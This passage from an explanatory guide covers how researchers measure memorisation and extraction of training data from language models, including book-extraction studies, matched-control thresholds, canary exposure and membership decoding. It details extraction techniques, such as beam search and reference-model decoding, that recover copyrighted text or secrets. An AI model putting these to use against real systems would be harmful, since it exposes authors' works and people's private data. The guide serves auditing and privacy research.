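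High coverage doesn't mean that someone could reconstruct the book this way. They would need to already have about half of it to use as prefixes. They might then need up to a thousand attempts, on average, for each missing piece, with nothing to show which output was correct.

A model can memorise far more of a text than a user could extract. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues measured both amounts for *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B. Using a threshold based on comparison with unseen text, they judged that the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of the novel. But suffixes with at least a 95 per cent chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3 per cent. A suffix at the threshold has a probability of 10⁻²¹ and would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for the same chance, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a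 thousand attempts per second.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a passage "extractably memorised" only if there is good evidence that the model has memorised it, and if the model will almost certainly produce it within a realistic query budget. Their figure of 100,000 queries is only an illustration, and it applies to each passage separately, so extracting everything in the 12.3 per cent could take far more.

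### Counting near-exact copies

All the measures so far require an exact match, so an output with an extra space or a different spelling counts as a complete failure. A tester can allow for small differences by counting edits. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. If each word is one token, "nine brass keys on a ring" and "nine brass keys upon a ring" are one edit apart.

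The near-verbatim probability is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs within a chosen distance of the original. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B. The exact suffix had a probability of 14.3 per cent. The greedy continuation, which differed slightly, had a probability of 14.8 per cent, and a third version had 6.7 per cent. The chance of getting one of these three was 35.8 per cent, two and a half times the chance of getting the exact suffix.

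There are too many possible versions to score individually. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion versions of a 50-token suffix differ from it by at most two substitutions. An alternative is to generate many outputs and count the close ones, but this takes a lot of compute. If the near-verbatim probability is 0.1 per cent, about 3,000 samples are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one close copy, and about 100,000 to estimate the probability reliably.

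The paper's method, decoding-constrained beam search, looks for the most probable continuations directly:

1. Extend the prefix by each of the 40 most probable next tokens, and keep the 20 most probable results.
2. Extend each of those 20 by its own 40 most probable tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and again keep the best 20. Repeat this for each further token.
3. At the fiftieth token, keep all 800 candidates along with their exact probabilities.
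4. Discard those more than five edits from the original, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

The total is a lower bound, because the search finds only some of the near-exact copies. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 ordinary samples.

Twenty candidates can be enough because a suffix with a probability of 0.1 per cent or more must follow the model's first choice at 41 or more of its 50 positions. Any other token has a probability of at most 0.5, so ten of them would bring the suffix's probability below 0.1 per cent (0.5¹⁰ is about 0.00098). The search also keeps mostly to first choices, but it can still lose a suffix whose early tokens are less probable than those of 20 other candidates.

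In a check on one *Gatsby* passage with Llama 2 7B, the search found 89.4 per cent of the probability that Cooper and colleagues estimated from 10,000 samples. For the Llama 1 13B passage above, it found a total probability of 71.6 per cent, five times that of the exact suffix.

The table shows how much the choice of method matters for 10,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data. The second row counts passages with a probability of at least 0.1 per cent. Its figures all come from beam search and are lower bounds.

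| Method | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one attempt | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic extraction | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The lowest figure is less than a quarter of the highest, for the same model and passages. Rates stayed close to zero for Wikipedia text from after the model's training, so looser scoring alone does not explain the extra matches. The greedy test with five edits allowed also found more passages than probabilistic extraction with exact matching. Allowing edits requires no further generation, so it is an easy improvement for testers with limited computing power.

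Exact matching misses more memorised text in larger models. For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 *Gatsby* passages had at least a 0.1 per cent probability of being reproduced only when near-exact copies counted, compared with 76 for the 7-billion-parameter model. For 1,289 of the 1,606, the exact suffix had a probability of zero under the top-40 rule. Many differences were in spelling or punctuation, such as a space after a dash. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from several editions of the novel.

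Beam search is less useful for very improbable text. Every exact copy is also a near-exact copy, so near-verbatim coverage should never be lower than exact coverage. But for *The Da Vinci Code* at the lowest threshold, Cooper and colleagues found 51.5 per cent near-verbatim coverage and 68.5 per cent exact coverage, because beam search had missed passages that teacher forcing could score directly. When they counted only text probable enough to be reproduced within 100,000 attempts, near-verbatim coverage was higher, at 18.7 per cent against 12.3 per cent.

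A tolerance of five edits is unsuitable for passwords and account numbers. Even in prose, the five changed tokens could include a name or a date.

The formula for the query budget *n* assumes repeated sampling with the same prompt. A person running an open-weight model can instead use beam search, which often produces a near-exact copy in one run when the exact suffix has a sampling probability of only about 0.1 per cent. The thousands of attempts given by the formula may therefore greatly overstate the effort needed.

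### Two hundred books and fourteen models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, first posted in 2025, applied the sliding window to 200 books and 14 models, in more than 3,000 experiments that took 394 days of computing time on graphics processors. All the books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that was part of the training data for the Llama and Pythia models in the study. The researchers chose 100 books at random and the other 100 to include works by authors suing Meta, popular books and obscure ones, so the full set is not representative of Books3.

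Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, as far as this test could detect. Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised the most, could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of random Books3 passages with a probability of at least 0.1 per cent. But it had memorised a few books almost completely. The table compares coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

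| Model | Book | Coverage at *p* ≥ 1% | Coverage at *p* ≥ 10% | Coverage at *p* ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

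All three models were trained on both books. At the main threshold of 0.1 per cent, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was 96.3 per cent for *Harry Potter*, about 49.1 per cent for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* (one of the randomly chosen books) and 12.5 per cent for Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Its coverage of David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* included almost nothing beyond the copyright notice.

These figures also depend on prefix length. Coverage of *Beloved* rose to nearly 80 per cent with prefixes of 800 tokens instead of 50. Low coverage with 50-token prefixes therefore does not show that a model has memorised little of a book.

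Models of similar size can memorise very different amounts of the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 3.9 per cent for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B, roughly a tenth of Llama's figure. Within the Llama family, newer models generally memorised more than older ones of the same size. Larger models usually memorised more than smaller ones, although at the 50 per cent threshold Pythia 12B had higher coverage of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B. Coverage in that case was too low for the difference to matter much.

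The study cannot separate the causes of these differences. The models differ in their training data, how many times they were trained on each text and other aspects of training. The developers of DeepSeek and Qwen have not disclosed whether they used Books3. Some memorised passages may also come from sources other than the book. The seven largest models that might have trained on Books3 had all memorised the same two regions of *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that also appear on many websites.

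Coverage measures a book in separate pieces, each with its own prefix from the original. To test whether a model could produce a whole book in sequence, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and let it continue by beam search, 50 tokens at a time. The prompt held at most the latest 3,000 tokens, so the opening words soon dropped out and only the model's own output remained.

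The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page novel. After minor clean-up, the researchers compared the two texts word by word and found a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most differences were in spacing, capital letters or how italics were marked, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

The researchers helped the model by trying a handful of settings and openings. Because it tended to stop at the end of a chapter, their software also inserted the heading "CHAPTER" and the next number. Neither kind of help could have supplied the text of the novel, so almost all of it must have come from the weights. The researchers describe this as an extreme case, unlike most of the other books they tested. They also used a base model, which had no safety training.

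## Telling memorised text from predictable text

A model that reproduces nearly all of a 304-page novel from its opening words has clearly memorised the book. Most tests produce much weaker evidence, such as a ten-word match or a probability of one in a million, and a capable model can sometimes match these results on text it has never seen. To interpret such a result, a tester needs to know how the model performs on the same test with unseen text.

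### Why a match proves little on its own

The problem is most obvious in the "repeat after me" test described earlier, in which the prompt already contains the passage. OLMo 2 exactly repeated 70.1 per cent of the passages from its training data and 70.6 per cent of the unseen ones. A tester who tried only the training passages might wrongly report a very high extraction rate.

More sophisticated methods can fail in the same way. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues count a text as memorised if a search algorithm can find a prompt that makes the model output the text and has fewer tokens than it. Cooper and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B with a slightly relaxed criterion, requiring the prompt to give the text an average probability of at least 0.9 per token. They found a 14-token prompt for the ice hockey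 player Wayne Gretzky's much-quoted 17-token line about the shots you don't take. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained, but that prompt reused several words from the remark.

Llama 2 may well have memorised Gretzky's line. The experiment shows only that success with this method can't establish it.

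Some text is also easy to continue without help from the prompt. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues found that their first extraction attempts produced many false positives, including the numbers from 1 to 100 and short phrases repeated many times. They filtered these out by comparing the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model, or with how well ordinary file compression shrank the text. Each filter catches a particular kind of predictable text, but a comparison with similar passages that the model has not seen can catch every kind, provided the passages really are comparable.

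### Setting a threshold from matched controls

Cooper and colleagues turn that comparison into a formal test:

1. Before looking at any scores, fix the model, the decoding rule, the way of choosing prompts, the scoring method and an acceptable false-positive rate.
2. Collect matched controls. They should have the same source, format and length as the passages under test, and the model must not have seen them.
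3. Score the passages and the controls in exactly the same way.
4. Use the controls' scores to set a threshold, and claim memorisation only for passages that score above it.

Anything that raises scores whether or not a passage was in the training data also raises the threshold. In the "repeat after me" test, the controls score as high as the passages from the training data, so no passage exceeds the threshold and the tester does not claim that any were memorised.

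The test ranks each passage among the controls. For a passage *s* and N controls, the conformal p-value is the share of all N + 1 texts that score at least as high as *s*, counting *s* itself:

p-value(*s*) = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as *s*) ÷ (N + 1)

Suppose a tester has 999 controls and will accept a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If nine controls score at least as high as the passage, its p-value is (1 + 9) ÷ 1,000 = 0.01, which is just low enough. If ten do, the p-value is 0.011, which is too high. The passage must therefore score strictly higher than the tenth-highest control. With N controls and a false-positive rate of α, the threshold is the K-th highest control score, where K is α × (N + 1), rounded down.

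If the model has never seen the passage, and the tester chose it in the same way as the controls, its score comes from the same distribution as theirs. The passage is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top ten is 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 999 controls, the lowest possible false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent, and the threshold is the highest control score. A rate of 0.01 per cent requires at least 9,999 controls.

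The chosen rate is also an average over all the sets of controls that the tester might have drawn. If the scores are independent, the true rate for a particular threshold follows a Beta(K, N − K + 1) distribution. In the example with 999 controls, the true rate would fall between about 0.5 and 1.7 per cent for 95 per cent of such sets.

The false-claim rate applies to each passage separately, so a tester who screens 10,000 unseen passages at 1 per cent should expect about 100 false claims. With the simplest correction, keeping the chance of even one false claim among 5,000 passages below 5 per cent would require 99,999 controls. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less demanding because it limits only the expected share of false claims among all the claims made.

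As with any failed extraction attempt, a passage that fails the test may still be in the model's weights.

### How long a match has to be

Cooper and colleagues applied this approach to OLMo 2 32B, a base model with public training data. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, which were in the training data, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to continue with either the next 10 or the next 50.

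Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no, so the controls determine the false-positive rate and the tester cannot choose it. If the model reproduces *m* of N controls, the false-positive floor is (*m* + 1) ÷ (N + 1). Probabilities let the tester choose the rate. The lower half of the table uses them, with top-40 sampling and a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent. The last row subtracts that rate from the share of seen passages above the threshold.

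| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| **Greedy decoding** | | |
| Seen passages reproduced | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Floor as a share of the seen rate | about 24% | about 5% |
| **Generation probability** | | |
| Threshold set by the controls | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Seen passages above it, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

A tester who checked only the training passages, with 10-token suffixes, would have reported that 7.54 per cent were memorised. The same test finds matches at about a quarter of that rate in text that the model cannot have memorised. The tester could not tell from this comparison which individual matches are false.

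With single-token suffixes, the model reproduced 65 per cent of the seen passages and 58 per cent of the unseen ones. The gap was widest, at roughly ten percentage points, with suffixes of about three tokens, but the false-positive rate at that length was about 22 per cent. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced 37 of the 5,000 seen passages and one of the unseen ones.

The calibrated figures in the last row show more memorisation for longer suffixes, whereas the raw match rates seem to show ten times as much for shorter ones. A model can often predict the next ten tokens of an encyclopedia entry it hasn't memorised, so the threshold for ten tokens has to be extremely high, averaging about 0.995 per token. It can hardly ever predict the next fifty, so the threshold for fifty tokens is lower, averaging about 0.79 per token, and more of the memorised passages clear it.

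These results support the usual minimum of 50 tokens for a verbatim match, at least for prose like Wikipedia's. That minimum isn't safe for every text, because length is only a rough substitute for unpredictability. A numbered list or a standard software licence can stay predictable for much longer, while a random 20-character access key is almost impossible to guess. Anyone who counts shorter matches, such as the five-word runs in a disputed fine-tuning study from 2026, needs controls to show how often unseen text would match too.

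Controls also matter when comparing models of different sizes, because larger models are better at predicting text they haven't seen. Cooper and colleagues set separate thresholds for three sizes of OLMo 2, this time sampling from the full vocabulary. At a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent, the calibrated memorisation rate was 7.62 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.08 per cent for the 13-billion and 11.38 per cent for the 32-billion. Larger models therefore seem to memorise more, as well as being better at prediction. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent, however, the two larger models had almost the same memorisation rate, at 3.68 and 3.70 per cent.

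### Comparing one book with another

An author or publisher usually wants to know about one particular book. The ranking test does not suit that question because the sliding window divides a book into thousands of overlapping passages, which are not independent draws from a larger pool. Cooper and colleagues instead compare the whole book with a newer one by the same author, published after the model was trained. They take the highest score of any passage in the newer book, excluding its quotations from older works, and round it up to the next power of ten to set the threshold.

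They did this for Llama 3.1 70B and four Books3 titles from its training data. The last column shows how much of each book remains if the threshold is 100,000 times higher.

| Book in the training data | Newer book by the same author | Threshold | Share memorised | Share at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
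| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | – |

The thresholds are so low because even a fluent model rarely gives the next word in a new novel a high probability. A probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens corresponds to an average of 0.38 per token, and no passage of Dan Brown's own prose in *The Secret of Secrets* scored higher. Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* is a useful check on the method. The model was trained on the book, yet only one of its thousands of passages scored above the threshold.

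The study of 200 books used a threshold of 0.1 per cent, which is 10¹⁸ times higher than the highest threshold in the table. Ordinary predictability is therefore very unlikely to explain the high coverage that the study reported for novels such as *Harry Potter*.

A comparison between two books can't give a false-positive rate, because a single control book sets the threshold, and another might set it higher or lower. The threshold also depends on the model. With *The Message* as the control, it was 10⁻²⁴ for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 10⁻³⁶ for the 8-billion one. The last column is worth reporting because claims about passages just above the threshold are the least secure. Raising the threshold 100,000-fold reduces the share of passages above it by 13 percentage points for *The Da Vinci Code* but only 3 for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

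### Memorised and extractable

As the earlier figures for *The Da Vinci Code* showed, a model can memorise far more of a text than it will ever reproduce. The definition of "extractable memorisation" that Cooper and colleagues propose therefore has two parts. For a given procedure, a query budget *n* and a tolerance δ, a passage is extractably memorised if:

1. its score clears the threshold set by matched controls; and
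2. the model produces it within *n* queries with a probability of at least 1 − δ, either by sampling or by another decoding method of similar cost.

By the attempts formula, a text must have a probability of at least 0.00003 per query to appear within 100,000 queries with no more than a 5 per cent chance of failure. When the model samples its output and the copy has to be exact, adding this condition cuts the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that qualifies from 68.5 to 12.3 per cent.

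Including other decoding methods makes a small difference here. Beam search, which took about as much computation as drawing 20 samples per passage, reproduced 10.4 per cent of the novel exactly. This included 1.8 per cent of the novel that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts.

A model can reproduce predictable text without having memorised it. For example, it will readily continue "I love you, I love you", but it would do the same with a repeated phrase it had never seen, so the continuation is not evidence of memorisation.

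Someone who wants to know what is stored in the weights needs only the first condition. An operator who wants to know what users might see has to consider both, and may not care whether the model memorised a leaked password or guessed it.

The two conditions also answer a common objection to extraction evidence, that a program choosing words at random will produce any text if it runs long enough. Any passage of *The Da Vinci Code* that the model will almost certainly produce within 100,000 attempts has a probability at least 3 × 10¹⁶ times the threshold set by Brown's newer novel, a difference too large for luck to plausibly explain.

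### When the controls are wrong

A control is useful only if the model hasn't seen it, and a recent date doesn't guarantee that, because new encyclopedia entries and novels can reuse older text. After an exhaustive check, Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained text from before the model's training cutoff. One of the 12 was the only control that greedy decoding had reproduced at 50 tokens, so the floor of 0.04 per cent is probably too high.

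A few contaminated controls can hide most of the memorisation that a test would otherwise find. Ten of the 12 contaminated controls were among the highest-scoring controls. At the strictest false-positive rate that 5,000 controls allow, about 0.02 per cent, the highest control score sets the threshold. Removing the contaminated controls raised the calibrated memorisation rate from 0.44 per cent to 3.06 per cent.

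Contaminated controls make a test less likely to detect memorisation, so the contamination cannot cause a false positive. But a developer reporting on its own model would benefit from missed memorisation, so readers of its report should ask how it checked the controls.

A tester who simply deletes the highest-scoring controls will lower the threshold and create false positives. Cooper and colleagues removed a passage from the control books only after tracing it to an earlier source. An AI model searched the web for sources, and a person verified each result. In *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, the team removed lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the novel quotes repeatedly.

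Poorly matched controls cause the opposite error if they are harder to predict than the passages under test, because the threshold will be too low and unseen passages will exceed it. Thresholds set using novels would be far too low for Wikipedia. About 10 per cent of the unseen Wikipedia passages had a 50-token suffix with a probability above zero under top-40 sampling, so a threshold close to zero could have misclassified up to that share as memorised. Ravichander and colleagues' comparison of *New York Times* and CNN articles had a similar weakness.

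Some texts have no good match. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so a tester has no new Sherlock Holmes stories by him to use for comparison and would have to use recent detective fiction by other writers, or recent English prose in general. Cooper and colleagues accept such comparisons if the tester describes the controls and limits the claim accordingly.

### Can models complete text they never saw?

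Two papers from 2025 argue that extraction is weaker evidence than it seems, based on experiments in which the researchers controlled the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 25. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents.

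The researchers then deleted every exact copy of those 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to about 40 per cent of them. A tester who took these completions as proof that the new model had trained on the exact sequences would have been wrong every time. Even after the researchers deleted every stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, a retrained model completed about 1 per cent of the sequences.

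In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took existing models and chose texts of about 1,000 characters that were either too recent to be in the models' training data or extremely unlikely to be in it. They made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each text, for example by replacing about half the tokens with random ones or by switching letters at random between upper and lower case. After brief further training on copies with half the tokens replaced, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete one of the texts word for word, although the further training data contained no long exact match for it. But the models mostly failed to reassemble a text when the researchers cut it into short pieces surrounded by random tokens.

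Morris and colleagues make the more basic objection that producing a text does not show that the model memorised it. A model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen, and the output looks the same as a memorised answer.

The researchers tested how far this applies to ordinary text by training small models on 64-token sequences from the web, after removing all duplicates. With very small training sets, the models could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the sets grew, the extraction rate fell until it almost matched the rate for 10,000 unseen sequences. The researchers conclude that, in a sufficiently large dataset without duplicates, generalisation accounts for all successful extraction.

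They propose to measure memorisation by how much better the model predicts a text than a reference model does:

bits memorised = log₂(max(P(model), P(reference)) ÷ P(reference))

In the invented example of the lamplighter's keys, the model that had memorised the sentence gave its ending a probability of 0.84, and the other model gave it 0.00003. If the second model is the reference, the first has memorised about 15 bits. This comparison needs no matched controls, but the result depends on the reference model. For a commercial chatbot, a tester may struggle to find a reference model that predicts equally well and hasn't been trained on the same popular texts.

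Cooper and colleagues agree that a match needs a baseline, but reply that both papers treat some text as unseen when the training data contained nearly identical copies of it. By their definition, a passage counts as part of the training data if it differs from some training text by only a few edits, so a model that completes such a passage is still reproducing memorised text.

Liu and colleagues' findings largely support this reply. They took a random sample of the sequences that their retrained models still completed, searched the training data for similar text, and found near-duplicates of every one. They found no sequence that a model had composed creatively. The sequences that models still completed after the strictest deletion were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which matched controls would also show to be predictable. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the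 deletion experiment with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Many of the passages that the original model completed were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist on the web in many slightly different versions.

One example in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) is a copyright notice dated 2013. Deleting exact copies would not remove the same notice with a different year.

The reply is less convincing against Morris and colleagues, who took care to remove duplicates. Cooper and colleagues don't measure how many near-duplicates remained. A better answer is that the result applies to small models and to text that occurs only once in a dataset too large for them to store, whereas real training data contain many copies of popular texts. The Wikipedia experiment also compared seen and unseen passages, and the rates did not converge. Greedy decoding reproduced 37 seen passages of 50 tokens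 and one contaminated control.

The two sides still differ over what counts as a copy. Cooper and colleagues allow up to five edits in 50 tokens when they measure near-exact copies. The damaged copies in Liu and colleagues' second experiment had half their tokens replaced, or about 25 edits in 50, so they would not count as copies by that standard. Yet the models clearly learned the texts from them. Matched controls would show that such a text was not merely predictable, because the model could not complete a similar text that was not in its training data in any form. They would not show whether the training data held the original document, a set of excerpts or a garbled transcript, so a claim that a developer used one particular file needs further evidence, such as an error that appears only in that file.

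It is also unclear how well the largest models can reconstruct text from partial or altered copies. Liu and colleagues found that larger models were generally better at it, but the largest they tested had 9 billion parameters. Their deletion experiment only used models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and repeating it at the scale of a current commercial model would require training a model of that size twice.

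## Testing for personal data and secrets

A telephone number or password is usually far shorter than the 50 tokens that make a verbatim match convincing in ordinary prose. A six-digit code may be only two or three tokens long. With such short strings, the strength of a match as evidence of memorisation depends on how hard the string is to guess.

A random guess at a six-digit code has a one in a million chance of being right, but an email address can be much easier to guess. If a tester asks a model for the address of the invented Maribel Thornquay, the model may join her two names with a full stop and add a popular email provider. Many real addresses have this form, so the answer could be right even if hers was never in the training data. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of at least one correct guess, which reaches 63 per cent after 10,000 random guesses at a four-digit code.

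### Planting a secret and ranking it

A developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by planting a secret in the training data and checking how strongly the model favours it over the alternatives. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the method and called the planted secret a canary, after the birds that miners took underground. It has four steps:

1. Write a sentence with a gap, such as "Maribel Thornquay's locker code is ______", and define every value that could fill it.
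2. Pick one value at random and add the completed sentence to the training data a chosen number of times.
3. Train the model in the same way as the real product.
4. Compute the model's probability for the sentence with each possible value, and find the rank of the planted one.

The result is the secret's exposure, measured in bits:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

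A six-digit code has a million candidates, and log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9.

| Rank of the planted code | log₂(rank) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 19.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 500,000 | 18.9 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 0 |

Someone who tried codes in the model's order would find the code in the second row on the thousandth attempt, whereas random guessing would take about half a million attempts on average. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses needed.

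The codes that the tester didn't plant serve as closely matched controls, because the planted code was chosen at random from the same set. The rank divided by the number of candidates is the conformal p-value from the previous section, and exposure is the same number on a logarithmic scale. A code that the model has not memorised will therefore reach an exposure of 10 about once in 1,000 times.

A user may never see a secret that has high exposure. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, a planted nine-digit number ranked first among a billion candidates and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up. But the number began with 2, and the model's most likely first digit was 0, so greedy decoding would have missed it. A more thorough search could still have recovered it, as could a user who already knew the first few digits.

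Exposure values are comparable only between secrets with the same number of candidates. A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates, so its exposure can't exceed 13.3 bits. For longer secrets, ranking every candidate takes too much computation, so testers often rank the secret among a random sample. With 20,000 candidates, the highest possible result is 14.3 bits. A secret with that result ranked first in the sample, but might not rank first among all possible values. Carlini and colleagues also fitted a curve to the sampled scores and extrapolated from it. This can give estimates above the sample's limit, but their accuracy depends on how well the curve describes the scores.

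They used the method on Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. It was trained on more than a billion word sequences, and even a phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs completely memorised a phrase planted four times. According to *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), the measure has since influenced audits of other production systems.

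### Why a planted secret can give false reassurance

A planted secret that is hard to memorise can make a leaky model look safe. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* that developers have underestimated leakage this way by planting random tokens. They instead looked for secrets that would stand out more, usually a single token attached to a passage of ordinary text. They tried the rarest tokens in the data, improbable pairs of tokens, tokens to which the model assigned a low probability, and new tokens added to the vocabulary for the test.

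After fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), the researchers measured what share of the planted secrets they could tell apart from similar unused ones while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the unused ones. For the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the share was 4.2 per cent with random tokens, 15.0 per cent with the rarest tokens and 49.6 per cent with new tokens. The last figure is close to a worst case, since real passwords consist of tokens that also occur elsewhere. The test shows only that a secret was in the training data, not that anyone could extract it.

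The rest of the training data also matters. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' queries. They added 64 records with invented customers, each with a four-digit reference that the model had to include in its reply. In some training runs the customer's message showed the reference, and in others they redacted it. They measured exposure with the reference hidden. Every row of the table except the first comes from training with redacted messages.

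| Training condition | Copies of each record | Median exposure (maximum 13.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference visible in the message | 64 | below 1.2 |
| Reference redacted | 16 | 13.3 |
| Copies in the first fifth of training, constant learning rate | 8 | 3.7 |
| Copies in the last fifth, constant learning rate | 8 | 13.3 |
| Copies in the first fifth, falling learning rate | 8 | 8.8 |
| Copies in the last fifth, falling learning rate | 8 | 1.3 |
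| All planted records have four copies | 4 | 3.4 |
| Other planted records have different numbers of copies | 4 | 13.3 |

When the message shows the reference, the model can produce the right reply by copying, so training does little to make it associate the reference with the customer. Even after 64 copies in training, the model still repeated whatever reference the researchers substituted. A tester who left the original reference in the prompt would therefore have seen perfect "extraction", even though the model could not recall the reference.

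The effect of timing probably reverses because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. The effect of late copies has less time to fade, but they hardly change the weights if the rate has fallen close to zero by then. The study doesn't establish why other planted records raise exposure so much.

Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced, trying several plausible timings, and reporting exposure separately from exact recovery. They also warn that their results don't translate into a leakage rate for real private records. If a company's training examples contain an account number in both the request and the reply, a test that plants a secret only in the reply will probably overstate the risk. A test that plants the secret in both will understate the risk if the real account numbers appear only in the replies.

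### Partly memorised text and membership decoding

The nine-digit number that ranked first but that greedy decoding didn't produce is an example of partial memorisation. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri (2026) measure this with *k*, the number of tokens in a passage's ending that are not the model's most probable prediction, given the true text before each one. The Pythia 12B passage described earlier, in which only the 37th token ranked second, has a *k* of 1.

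Chen and Shokri used Pythia 6.9B to score the last ten tokens of 7,000 training passages. On average across seven kinds of text, 10.5 per cent of the endings had a *k* of 0, so greedy decoding would reproduce them. Another 8.2 per cent had a *k* of 1, and 10.6 per cent had a *k* of 2. They describe the 89.5 per cent of endings with a *k* above 0 as partly memorised. That goes beyond their evidence, because they counted *k* only for training passages, and the Wikipedia controls showed that a model can complete some ten-token endings it has never seen.

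Their extraction method, membership decoding, tries to correct the few tokens that greedy decoding gets wrong. It assumes that the attacker has:

- the true text before the missing part (more than 100 tokens in the main experiments);
- the model's probabilities for its 20 most likely next tokens;
- a reference model that divides text into the same tokens and has memorised less.

At each step, the method scores the 20 tokens and takes the highest:

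score = 2 × P(target model) ÷ (1.5 × P(reference model) + 0.5)

For example, suppose the target model gives a common word a probability of 0.40 and the true next token 0.35, while the reference model gives them 0.38 and 0.02. Greedy decoding picks the common word. Membership decoding scores the common word at 0.75 and the true token at 1.32, so it picks the true token. The target model gives that token a much higher probability than the reference model does, which suggests that the token came from the training data.

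The formula can move a token ahead of the model's first choice only if the token has more than a quarter of the first choice's probability, because the denominator always lies between 0.5 and 2. Dropping the constant 0.5 would remove this limit, but it would also favour any improbable token to which the reference model gave an even lower probability. When Chen and Shokri tried a plain ratio of the two probabilities, it recovered almost nothing.

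With Pythia 6.9B, membership decoding recovered on average 9.1 per cent of the endings in which greedy decoding got one token wrong, and 0.2 per cent of those in which it got two wrong. However, membership decoding lost 12.9 per cent of the endings that greedy decoding gets right, because it sometimes changed a token that was already correct. A tester should therefore use both methods. Sampling ten endings or using a small beam search had no significant advantage over membership decoding, but those methods can also recover endings that greedy decoding misses.

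The test passages contained no sensitive personal data, so the results don't show how often the method would recover a real password. The method also fails whenever the true token is outside the top 20, which happened in about a fifth of the cases where greedy decoding chose the wrong token.

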